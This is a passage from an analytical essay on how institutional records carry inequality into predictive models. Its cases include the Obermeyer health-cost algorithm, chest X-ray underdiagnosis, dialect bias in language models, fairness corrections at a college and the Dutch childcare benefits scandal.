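The best-documented case comes from American health care. Many health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a widely used one in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Outsiders can rarely examine a commercial algorithm closely, but this team had its inputs, target and scores, as well as the patients' later health records.

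The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year. The claims included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of scores and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The sample consisted of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015, all of them insured.

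At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings, which depend less on a doctor's judgement than a diagnosis does, also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The difference came from spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. When the researchers compared patients with the same specific conditions, the gap was $1,144, so part of the larger figure reflects a different mix of illnesses. Black patients also had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

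To estimate how many places the bias affected, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection without it. They swapped a white patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Himmelreich and Lim misread these figures as the percentages of Black patients who received help and who should have received it. The 46.5 per cent is a benchmark, because the simulation used each patient's actual number of conditions, which a working algorithm would have to predict.

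### Cost, need and access

A simple formula shows how this happens. Let N be a patient's need, expressed as what appropriate care would cost, and let a be the access rate, the fraction of that care which people in the patient's group actually receive. Then

recorded cost = a × N

An accurate model predicts a × N. If the hospital selects everyone whose predicted cost is at least c, it selects the patients for whom

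N ≥ c / a

Members of a group that receives less of the care it needs must be sicker to qualify. Suppose appropriate care costs $2,000 a year for each chronic condition, white patients receive all of it, Black patients receive 80 per cent, and the cut-off is $8,000. A white patient qualifies with four conditions. A Black patient with four conditions costs $6,400, so she needs five to qualify. These numbers are invented, but the ratio of four to five is close to that of the 3.8 and 4.8 conditions the researchers found. In reality, access varies within each group and between kinds of treatment, so no single rate describes it.

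Leaving out race doesn't solve the problem. Last year's costs are among the inputs, and they already equal need times access, so a model can do well by roughly repeating them. Greater accuracy doesn't help either, since $6,400 is the correct prediction. Adding inputs can make the problem worse. The distance from a patient's home to the nearest clinic might be strongly related to how much care she gets but only weakly related to how ill she is. Including it would then improve the cost predictions but distort the ranking by need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) revisits the health care case to study this choice of inputs.

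The formula also explains why an ordinary check finds nothing. A developer who wants to know whether the model is fair might compare predicted with recorded costs in each group. For an accurate model,

predicted cost / recorded cost = (a × N) / (a × N) = 1

The access rate cancels out, whatever it is. It would remain if the developer divided predicted cost by need, but the data don't include need. Obermeyer and colleagues ran the cost check, and the algorithm passed. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and care for white patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A regulator who saw only these results could reasonably have concluded that the algorithm was unbiased.

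Coston proposes a test for models that predict the wrong thing. The evaluator names at least one permissible outcome, which is a reasonable stand-in for the real aim, and one impermissible outcome, such as race. The model passes if the data show that its expected error is larger for the impermissible outcome than for every permissible one. In an admissions example, the model passed for gender but not for race, although failing to pass is inconclusive.

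The test would probably have missed the fault in the health care algorithm if race had been the impermissible outcome, because the algorithm presumably predicted costs much better than it predicted race. To catch the fault, an evaluator would have had to name high cost as the impermissible outcome and illness as the permissible one, and have data on both. An evaluator would have had little reason to choose those outcomes without already suspecting that the algorithm was predicting cost instead of illness.

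### What an explanation of the score would have shown

Smart and Kasirzadeh argue that a model-level explanation of this algorithm would probably have highlighted the importance of cost without exposing the racial bias behind it. They didn't compute one, but the invented example illustrates their point. Suppose the model predicts that each patient will cost the same as last year, and the average patient costs $4,000. SHAP then assigns +$4,000 to last year's cost for a white patient with four conditions, and +$2,400 for a Black patient with the same four conditions. Both attributions are faithful to the model, but they don't reveal that the Black patient went without some of the care she needed.

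A counterfactual explanation would tell the patient that she would have got a place if her care had cost $1,600 more. An alert reader might then rightly ask why spending should count as evidence of need. So the explanation could be more useful than Smart and Kasirzadeh suggest, though answering that question takes information from elsewhere.

The researchers needed to know each patient's race, which the algorithm did not receive, and how ill each patient was. The inputs included some evidence of illness, because insurance claims contain diagnoses, but the algorithm used those diagnoses only to predict costs. The researchers had to count each patient's conditions separately and compare the counts with the algorithm's scores.

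Even that comparison doesn't explain why spending was lower. Insurance can't be the reason, since everyone in the sample had it. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, work and childcare keep poorer patients away, and that relations with doctors also matter. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Patients assigned to Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care. They also mention studies that trace Black patients' mistrust of medicine partly to the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. Himmelreich and Lim doubt this, because too few Black Americans know about Tuskegee for it to explain the mistrust directly. Examining the algorithm couldn't settle that disagreement.

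### What a different target repaired

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and changed only the target. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. Of the patients held back from training, the table describes the 3 per cent whom each model ranked highest.

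| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Their share of all patients' costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The patients selected this way accounted for less of the spending and more of the illness than those selected by cost, which suits a programme meant to manage illness.

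Doctors did not correct for the effect of the original prediction target. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the hospital had enrolled the same number of patients by predicted chronic conditions, 29.2 per cent would have been Black.

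The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the company and the researchers replaced cost with an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that such biases can be fixed without special statistical techniques for fairness. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) reports that a measure called AEquity, applied to a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, could identify the least biased of the same three targets, which suggests that finding a better target may not take much data.

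The programme was partly meant to save money, but even a hospital that cared only about money would have a reason to predict avoidable costs rather than total costs. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, these programmes don't reduce costs overall. They mainly prevent the emergencies that lead to very expensive treatment, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Switching the target to avoidable costs was enough to raise the Black share from 14.1 to 21.0 per cent. Yet when the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted costs.

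Changing the target from cost to need makes the selection fairer by removing the access rate a from the formula for the score, but it doesn't change patients' actual access to care. A Black patient who gets a place may now get better care. One who falls just short of the cut-off still lives as far from the clinic as before, and will still receive less treatment than an equally ill white patient.

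### When health records are the target

Predicting illness instead of cost does not fully solve the measurement problem, because data on illness also comes from records. A diagnosis appears in a patient's file only after a doctor has recognised the condition and entered it. The same formula then applies, with a recognition rate in place of the access rate.

In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) compared recorded diagnoses with blood values for 186,449 participants in UK Biobank, a research project that took blood from everyone who enrolled, whether or not a doctor thought a test necessary. Among people whose blood values were in the range for diabetes, 19 per cent had no record of the condition. The figure was 32 per cent for chronic kidney disease and 62 per cent for anaemia. Some of these people had borderline values, so a doctor might reasonably have decided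 not to diagnose them.

The team then trained models to choose which people without a diagnosis should have a test, some using recorded diagnoses and others using the blood results. The main models used gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. When each model chose a tenth of the people for testing, those trained on diagnoses found between 23 and 29 per cent fewer cases than those trained on blood results, depending on the condition.

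For diabetes, the whole difference came from non-white participants. The model trained on diagnoses found 32 per cent of their unrecorded cases. The model trained on blood results found 89 per cent, but it did so by selecting 74 per cent of all non-white participants without a diagnosis, of whom only about 3 per cent had values in the diabetes range. Jeong and colleagues also note that the blood test may read higher in South Asian and Black people than in other people with the same blood sugar, so it isn't a perfectly neutral standard.

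Anaemia showed the opposite pattern. Doctors recorded it within five years 14 percentage points more often in non-white participants than in white participants, and 11 points more often in the most deprived fifth than in the least deprived. The severity of the anaemia did not explain either difference. Adjusting an anaemia model on the assumption that records always understate illness in disadvantaged groups would have made the model worse.

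The choice of target also affected the evaluation. Among the boosting models for anaemia, the one that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at detecting low haemoglobin at enrolment. Many developers would have tested the models against future medical records and therefore picked the wrong one.

None of these studies shows the fault in a neural network, and Obermeyer and colleagues do not describe the commercial algorithm as one. The closest case is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which Artem Shmatko and colleagues trained on long sequences of diagnosis codes. According to Jeong and colleagues, its developers acknowledge that it also learns patterns that reflect only how the data were collected. That isn't evidence that the network treats any group unjustly. But the formula makes no assumption about the type of model, and a neural network flexible enough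 to predict recorded cost or diagnosis more accurately will also reproduce differences in access or recognition more accurately.

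## How institutional records carry inequality into neural networks

Even when developers choose a defensible target, such as whether a chest X-ray shows disease, the network learns only from the X-rays that hospitals took and shared, and from what somebody wrote about them. Some people never get an X-ray, which is a sampling problem. Others get one under different conditions from everyone else, which is a measurement problem. Still others are ill, but a doctor recorded them as healthy, which is a labelling problem. Medical imaging is a good place to study these problems because researchers have trained thousands of neural networks on the same few public collections and can check one another's results.

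### Who gets recorded

These collections include only patients at hospitals that share their data. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* cites a review of articles from 2015 to 2019, which found that the data for imaging models came largely from California, Massachusetts and New York, and that 34 states contributed none. The patients are also unrepresentative of the places they come from. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* points out that MIMIC-CXR, a collection from one Boston hospital that much of this research relies on, is skewed towards intensive-care and emergency patients.

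Scarcity matters because training minimises the average error over all records. If a group supplies a share p of them, then

average error = p × (error in the group) + (1 − p) × (error in everyone else)

When a group makes up 5 per cent of the training data, cutting everyone else's error by one percentage point lowers the average error as much as cutting the group's error by 19 points. Where the two conflict, training favours the majority. Black patients account for 5.4 per cent of the images in Stanford's CheXpert collection.

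A large network can often fit both groups, so having little data on one group doesn't always make the network less accurate for that group. The evidence on skin images is mixed. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* reports that software for outlining skin lesions scored 0.904 on light skin and 0.744 on dark skin, where 1 is a perfect match with the reference outline. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that separate malignant from benign lesions and found no significant difference by skin type. But they had only 689 test images of the darkest skin types, so they could have missed a moderate gap.

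Gaps in the records also limit what an auditor can find. The Boston hospital recorded race and insurance only for patients admitted to intensive care, which leaves about 100,000 X-rays without either. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* that only 49 per cent of the test images in a Vietnamese collection had the patient's sex recorded in a usable form, and 69 per cent lacked an age.

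### Patients whom the network calls healthy

The best-known study of inequality in these networks is by Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They trained a 121-layer network on each of three American collections and then on all three combined, about 700,000 images. The network received the images and nothing else about the patients. Its labels came from software that scanned radiologists' reports for mentions of disease. If the software found none of the diseases on its list, the X-ray got the label "no finding". For each group of patients, the researchers then measured

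underdiagnosis rate = P(network predicts "no finding" | label lists a disease)

In the Boston data, the network missed disease at a higher rate in women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and people on Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for people in two of these groups. It was higher for Hispanic women than for white women, for example. The same groups had fewer false alarms, so the network tended to label them healthy rather than simply being less accurate for them. The pattern was different at the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health, which admits people only if its doctors are studying their illness. There, the network missed disease most often in men and in patients over 80, though the figure for the over-80s is based on very few images.

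Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suspected that the labels were at fault, because doctors already underdiagnose some of these groups. A network could turn a modest failing of doctors into a much larger one. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all patients with a certain faint shadow on their X-ray are ill. Doctors report the disease in every ill patient in group A but in only four out of five in group B. Of every 100 patients with the shadow, the labels then show disease in 50 in group A and 40 in group B. A network that can tell the groups apart will learn to give these patients scores of 0.50 in group A and 0.40 in group B. If the hospital's cut-off is 0.42, the network flags everyone with the shadow in group A and nobody in group B. It therefore misses all 50 ill patients in group B, whereas the doctors missed 10.

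If the groups were the same size and the network could not tell them apart, it would give everyone a score of 0.45 and flag them all. The example therefore works only if the network can infer a patient's group from an X-ray.

### Race in the image

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that neural networks can predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, though radiologists widely assumed that X-rays did not reveal race. The paper measured the networks' performance by the AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random member of a group than to a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. The networks reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, and they could also predict race from images taken at hospitals that were not in their training data.

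The team then tried to find the cue the networks were using, but none of the proposed explanations accounted for the result. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Removing information about bone density made little difference, and a ninth of the image was usually enough for the prediction. Networks did better than chance even on images shrunk to four by four pixels.

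Other researchers emphasize how hospitals take the images. Portable machines usually produce a front-to-back view. In the data behind *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), 75.9 per cent of the X-rays of White patients had this view, compared with 66.1 per cent for Hispanic or Latino patients. *RadDiff* (2026) concludes that such non-biological differences largely drive the prediction of race. But the view alone can't explain much of it, since guessing from the view would separate those two groups with an AUC of 0.5 + (0.759 − 0.661)/2, or about 0.55. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted race less accurately from heart ultrasound than from X-rays, carried over poorly between institutions, and seemed to rely on known differences between the patient populations.

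A network's ability to recognise race from medical images does harm only if it changes the diagnosis, and Gichoya and colleagues, who reported this ability, say it is not the important issue. But it means that if doctors report disease less often in one group, a network can learn to do the same, even from images that carry no mention of race.

### Two explanations for the same gap

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) objected to the underdiagnosis study in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*. Suppose that, in the invented example, the doctors made no mistakes and the shadow really does mean disease in only 40 of every 100 patients in group B. The network's scores and the cut-off's effect would be the same. Some differences of this kind exist in the Stanford labels. Among women over 40, 7 per cent of White patients and 9 per cent of Asian and Black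 patients had the label "no finding". Among women under 40, 15 per cent of White, 14 per cent of Asian and 21 per cent of Black patients had it. A single cut-off will tend to miss more disease in the younger women even if every label is right.

The test could not distinguish between the explanations, because its labels came from the same reports as the training labels. It would detect no errors in a network that copied the doctors' omissions exactly, and would count a false alarm whenever a network caught an illness the doctors had missed. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found fewer false alarms in the underserved groups, which doesn't fit the second possibility, but their results are compatible both with biased labels and with real differences in how common disease is. *Causal Humility* makes the general point that a disparity alone doesn't establish whether discrimination, earlier disadvantage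 or measurement error produced it.

The remedy depends on whether the labels are right. If they are, the hospital can adjust the cut-off or reweight the data. If doctors systematically missed disease in one group, Bernhardt and colleagues see little alternative to having experts relabel the images. They add that the labelling software is also unreliable. Compared with radiologists' own annotations, its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was as low as 0.76 out of 1 for "no finding".

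Lotfinia and colleagues built 117 chest X-ray models by adding a simple classifier for one of 13 findings to each of nine existing image networks. They set each model's cut-off to catch 80 per cent of labelled cases. At the two hospitals that recorded race, no model ranked one racial group's images significantly less accurately than another's. But the false alarm rate differed significantly between racial groups in 107 models at the Boston hospital, by a median of 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding, and in 54 models at Stanford, by a median of 6.

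In most of the Boston models, groups with fewer false alarms also had more missed disease. For Boston patients under 40, the median model detected the finding in 70 per cent of the White patients' X-rays that had it and 50 per cent of the Hispanic patients'. The gap in false alarms was about as large when the underlying image network had trained on equal numbers from each racial category, and even when its weights were random. The gap therefore probably doesn't come from how one particular image network learned. Some groups have lower scores, so a shared cut-off flags them less often.

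This supports Bernhardt and colleagues' point about cut-offs, but it doesn't rule out bias in the doctors' reports. The labels again came from those reports, and a model can rank patients equally well across groups when judged by the labels but not when judged by who was ill. The tests could also have missed real differences in ranking. In Boston the median difference in AUC between racial groups was 0.060, and only a difference of about 0.082 or more would have counted as significant.

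The same study shows how easily differences in sampling can look like differences between racial groups. When the researchers pooled the hospitals' data, 40 of the 117 models appeared to rank some racial groups worse than others. All 552 Hispanic test patients came from Boston and most of the Asian patients came from Stanford, so the comparison was partly between two hospitals.

There is strong evidence that these networks miss disease more often in some groups, but only suggestive evidence that they learned this from doctors' underdiagnosis. In either case, two institutional practices made the gap possible: developers treated routine reports as the truth about who was ill, and they applied one cut-off to everyone. Pham and colleagues show that, for rare findings in the Boston data, changing only the cut-offs reduced the share of missed cases from 86.6 to 74.1 per cent, but produced about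 three times as many flagged findings for someone to review.

### Corrections that fail in a new hospital

Developers can also try to stop a network from using race, sex or age. One method trains a second network to guess the patient's group from the first network's internal features, and penalises the first whenever the guess is right. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared this and other corrections in 3,456 networks trained on the Boston data. Before correction, the more easily a network's features revealed a patient's group, the larger the gap in missed disease between groups tended to be. For race and fluid around the lungs, the correlation was 0.71. One would expect this if the networks used race, but it doesn't prove that they did.

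On new patients from Boston, several of the corrections closed most of the gaps with little loss of overall accuracy, although fairer models often gave less reliable probabilities. The researchers then tested the networks on five collections from Spain, Vietnam and other parts of the United States. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In another three, the gaps in Boston were only weakly related to those elsewhere.

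A network can also develop a disparity at a new hospital that it didn't have where it was trained. One network missed disease about equally often in women and men at Stanford, where it was trained, but in Boston its miss rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 points for men. A network learns the relation between a group and a disease in one hospital's files. That relation depends on who lives nearby, who has insurance, which doctors refer patients there and how staff take the images. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* gives an extreme case in which networks predicted pneumonia partly by recognising the hospital where the X-ray came from.

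A partial remedy was to choose the networks whose features revealed least about patients' groups, which led to smaller gaps at new hospitals than choosing those with the smallest gaps at the original hospital. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that randomly altering the training images also improves fairness and makes race harder to detect. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports that replacing a network's last layer and choosing additional cases to train on reduced gaps at both Stanford and Boston. Corrections can therefore work at a new hospital, but a developer can't promise that they will without data from that hospital.

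Newer systems learn without disease labels. CheXzero was trained to match Boston X-rays with their radiologists' reports, which avoided the errors of labelling software but still taught the network the doctors' judgements. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, compared it with three radiologists on 666 Stanford images. It matched or beat them on overall accuracy for several conditions, but its rate of missed disease varied more between groups than theirs did, especially between white men and Black women. The test set was small for comparisons of this kind.

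When asked to judge race from 480 X-rays, three radiologists did barely better than guessing. A simple classifier using CheXzero's internal features identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78.

### Dialect prejudice in language models

Language models learn from a different kind of record, the text that people and organisations have put online or in print. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested how models judge speakers of African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar that many Black Americans speak. They paired tweets in the dialect with versions in standard American English that had the same meaning, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". They then asked models to complete a sentence about the person who had said this, without mentioning race. For each adjective, they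 calculated

association = average over all pairs of log [ P(adjective | dialect version) / P(adjective | standard version) ]

A positive value means that the dialect makes the adjective more likely. The models, which ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, most associated the dialect with adjectives that were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded in surveys since the 1930s. They also matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of dialect speakers and 62.1 per cent of standard speakers. When choosing a sentence for murder, they chose death for 27.7 per cent of dialect speakers and 22.8 per cent of standard speakers.

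No court decides cases this way, so the trial shows an association but no actual harm. But employers do give applicants' writing to language models, and the association could matter there.

The models learned to link grammar with a person's character or status. Several practices could have contributed to that link. Schools, courts and large employers publish almost entirely in standard English, so text about professional success is rarely written in the dialect. Outsiders often write it down to mock or caricature its speakers. Developers who delete every web page containing a word from a list of offensive terms will also delete ordinary writing in the dialect if it uses some of those words harmlessly.

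Human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer, is poorly suited to finding bias against dialect speakers. A rater can mark down an openly racist answer, but will see nothing wrong with recommending a dialect speaker for a cleaning job unless they also see that the model recommended an office job when the same thing was said in standard English. Hofmann and colleagues found that GPT-4 chose adjectives such as "intelligent" and "ambitious" when asked directly about Black people, but associated the dialect with adjectives including "aggressive" and "ignorant". Feedback had improved what models stated about race without clearly improving what they inferred from dialect.

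Those models are now old, and more recent hiring tests have produced more mixed results. The models Karvonen and Marks tested favoured Black candidates, but some of those Arcuschin and colleagues tested favoured formal writing or better English. Neither experiment used African American English. Together, the results suggest that a model could pass a test that only changes the names on CVs and still penalise some applicants for how they write.

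### When better data helps

People often say that better data will solve all of these problems, and sometimes it does. When a record is wrong and a more accurate one exists, replacing it can work very well, as it did when Jeong and colleagues used blood results in their diabetes models. Data from the place where a model will be used also help. *The Case for Local AI Development* argues for using local data in southern Africa, where clinics screen former miners for tuberculosis and for silicosis, a lung disease caused by dust. Imported models tend to do worse there when the patients they were trained on differ from the miners.

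Collecting more data of the same kind can do little to correct biased labels. If doctors miss a fifth of the illness in one group, doubling the number of that group's X-rays also doubles the number of ill people labelled healthy. Using equal numbers from each group would give the network a more precise estimate of how the doctors diagnose, without correcting their mistakes. Relabelling the existing X-rays would not add the people who never reached a hospital.

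Sometimes the record is already accurate. Suppose a network reads former miners' X-rays perfectly. A clinic could use its output to find the men who need treatment, and an insurer could use the same output to refuse them cover. The injustice of that refusal began when mine operators let the men breathe the dust. Relabelling these men as healthy would only falsify the data and cause the clinic to miss them.

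*Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* describes a similar case in American housing. Redlining, the practice of marking districts as bad risks for lending partly because of who lived there, pushed Black households into particular neighbourhoods. Even an accurate postcode in today's records can carry that history into a model. Adding the district's school funding to the data, as the paper recommends, would at least identify something a government can change, unlike a postcode, but applicants from the district would still score badly until the schools received more funding.

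## How institutions buy, set up and act on predictions

As with the miners' X-rays, whether a model's output helps or harms people can depend on how an institution uses it, so the same model can cause different injustices at different institutions. Managers and officials determine that use when they sign a contract with a vendor, choose a cut-off, hire staff to handle flagged cases and decide what happens to the people flagged.

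### What a college can change in a model it has bought

Many colleges use early warning systems to predict which new students will fail to finish, so that advisers can contact them. The colleges usually buy these systems from vendors, who choose the inputs, the target and the training data. The college receives a probability of success for each student. If it thinks the results are unfair, it can do little except adjust them afterwards.

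In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested what such adjustments achieve, using 168,550 records of first-semester students at a public college in Ontario. They couldn't experiment on the college's own system, so they trained a stand-in of the same general type, an ensemble of decision trees, and treated it as closed. It predicted whether a student would finish the programme within the permitted time, which is how the college defines success. That definition doesn't distinguish students who run out of money from those who fail every exam.

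In this study a false positive is a struggling student whom no adviser sees, because the model predicts that the student will succeed. The share of struggling students who go unseen is

miss rate = P(model predicts success | student does not finish)

On 42,138 held-out records, the model predicted success for 91.6 per cent of international students and 75.6 per cent of domestic ones. The team then applied six published corrections, one characteristic at a time. The table gives the results of three corrections for residency.

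| Correction | Predicted to succeed: domestic | Predicted to succeed: international | Miss rate: domestic | Miss rate: international |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 91.6% | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| Relabelling borderline students | 71.3% | 92.1% | 38.4% | 58.2% |
| Correcting with a second model | 75.6% | 95.6% | 43.8% | 77.3% |
| Separate cut-offs for each group | 47.0% | 43.6% | 16.4% | 8.7% |

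The relabelling method applies to students whose predicted chance of success is between 40 and 60 per cent. It changes the prediction to success for those in the disadvantaged group and to failure for the rest. This version of the software treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. International students were outnumbered by domestic students but already had the higher rate of predicted success, so the correction widened the gap.

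The second method made the same assumption. It used another model to estimate how each prediction would change if the student's residency were different, and it changed the predictions for 706 international students from failure to success. Judging by the miss rates, about four in five of those students did not finish.

McConvey and colleagues describe the international students as already advantaged, since the model predicts success for more of them. That is true if a flag mainly brings stigma. If a flag brings useful help, the international students were already worse off, because the model missed more of those who were struggling. Relabelling would then have benefited domestic students, whose miss rate fell by more than five percentage points. The scores don't show which description fits, but the college could find out by looking at what its advisers do for flagged students.

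The researchers also ran the relabelling method with disadvantage defined as a lower rate of predicted success. The result looked fairer because the gap between the two groups shrank from 16.1 to 8.6 points, but the miss rate for domestic students rose to 49.9 per cent, leaving more of them without help.

They call this "fairness theatre", meaning that the figures on a college's dashboard improve while the students are no better off. In their clearest example, which concerns gender, the uncorrected model recognised 96.6 per cent of the women who would succeed and 93.1 per cent of the men. One correction method predicted success for nearly everybody, which raised these figures to 99.8 and 99.5 per cent and almost closed the gap. It also raised the miss rate for students who would not succeed, from 56.1 to 83.7 per cent among women and from 40.6 to 73.4 per cent among men.

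Separate cut-offs found far more of the struggling students, but only by flagging more than half of all students. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term. McConvey and colleagues reject this as unworkable, and it surely is for such a college. But the obstacle there is the advising budget, and a better algorithm wouldn't remove it.

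The exact rates are specific to one college and one stand-in model, and the team had no record of which students had received support in the past. A buyer of a neural network should be in the same position, since most of the corrections need only scores, group labels and past outcomes. A contract could give the college more control, such as a right to audit the training data or have the model retrained. McConvey and colleagues warn that audit rights often achieve little, because the systems are complex and vendors cooperate reluctantly.

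### Staff, cut-offs and the meaning of a flag

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that introducing a predictive model is a policy change and that researchers should evaluate it as one. They cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which an advising programme that used student data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. They also cite an observational study of Wisconsin's dropout warnings for schools, which suggested weak effects or none. The two programmes differed in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of advising, but the Wisconsin study suggests that a warning can go out without helping students.

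A widely used model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed 67 per cent of the patients who had it, while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all hospital patients. Lowering the cut-off for alerts would identify more of the patients with sepsis, but staff who get too many alerts begin to ignore them.

People often count on human judgement to correct a model's mistakes. In one large pilot, researchers randomly gave some caseworkers a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers, and the caseworkers largely ignored it. The doctors who could override the cost-based care algorithm hardly changed the share of Black patients. Both cases show that a human in the process may add very little protection. Neither shows officials overriding scores more often for one group than another, as the judge did in Selbst and colleagues' hypothetical court.

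A recent British case shows how much the harm from a false flag depends on what the institution does next. In 2025 the tax authority, HMRC, began using flight records to find families who might have left the country while still claiming child benefit. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC's anti-fraud intervention on child benefit*, HMRC at first suspended payments without telling the families beforehand. By January 2026 it had reinstated payments in more than 70 per cent of the initial cases. HMRC was matching two databases, a much simpler method than a neural network. If it had written to the families before stopping the money, the same false matches would have meant only a letter and some paperwork for most of them.

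### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case is far worse, and official inquiries have documented it well enough to distinguish the model's role from that of the rules. The Netherlands reimburses working and studying parents for part of their childcare costs, up to 96 per cent for those on low incomes and 33.3 per cent for those on high ones. The benefits agency, then part of the tax authority, paid the money in advance and worked out the final entitlement later, so parents could have to repay some of it. The government had been tightening fraud controls since 2011. In 2013, around the time of a scandal over benefit fraud by Bulgarians, the agency introduced a risk classification model for childcare and rent benefit.

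The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior finance minister in charge of benefits, explained the model in a letter to parliament. Staff trained the model on thousands of applications that officials had already judged correct or incorrect. It learned how much weight to give to indicators such as income, debts, family situation and the distance from home to the nursery. Nothing in the letter suggests that it was a neural network. Every month the model scored each new or changed application from 0 to 1 for risk of error. More than 90 per cent of applications scored below 0.2, and the agency had officials check the highest-scoring ones manually.

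The number of cases passed on for checks depended on how many officials were available, so a parent with the same score could be checked in one month but not in another. The officials saw neither the score nor the reason for it.

One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. People with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. Staff had included the indicator partly because of the Bulgarian fraud and partly because, in their experience, applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes. Its weight fell as the model received more correct applications from these applicants, and the agency dropped it from the childcare model in October 2018. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, ruled in 2020 that using it had been unlawful and discriminatory.

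In a second letter, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022) acknowledged that another indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, was linked to nationality. According to the agency's documents, the indicator was meant to show how long someone had been in the country. Between 2014 and 2019, officials checked about 79,000 people whom the model had selected. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among them, although nationality alone could never trigger a check.

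The repayment rule determined what happened next. Until the end of 2019 the agency applied the law strictly, and an official who found that a parent had left a small part of her own contribution unpaid could stop the benefit and reclaim it. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which draws on the official inquiries, reports that a missing signature on the childcare contract was enough for the agency to take back everything. A rule like this hits poor parents hardest even if officials choose whom to check by lottery. For €20,000 of childcare, a poor parent on the 96 per cent rate would owe €19,200 for a missing signature, while a better-off parent on the 33.3 per cent rate would owe €6,660.

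The agency automatically gave a further label, "intent or gross negligence", to parents it had labelled as fraudsters if they owed more than €3,000. Nobody verified this label, which barred parents from repaying in instalments. They had to repay the whole sum at once, and some lost their homes.

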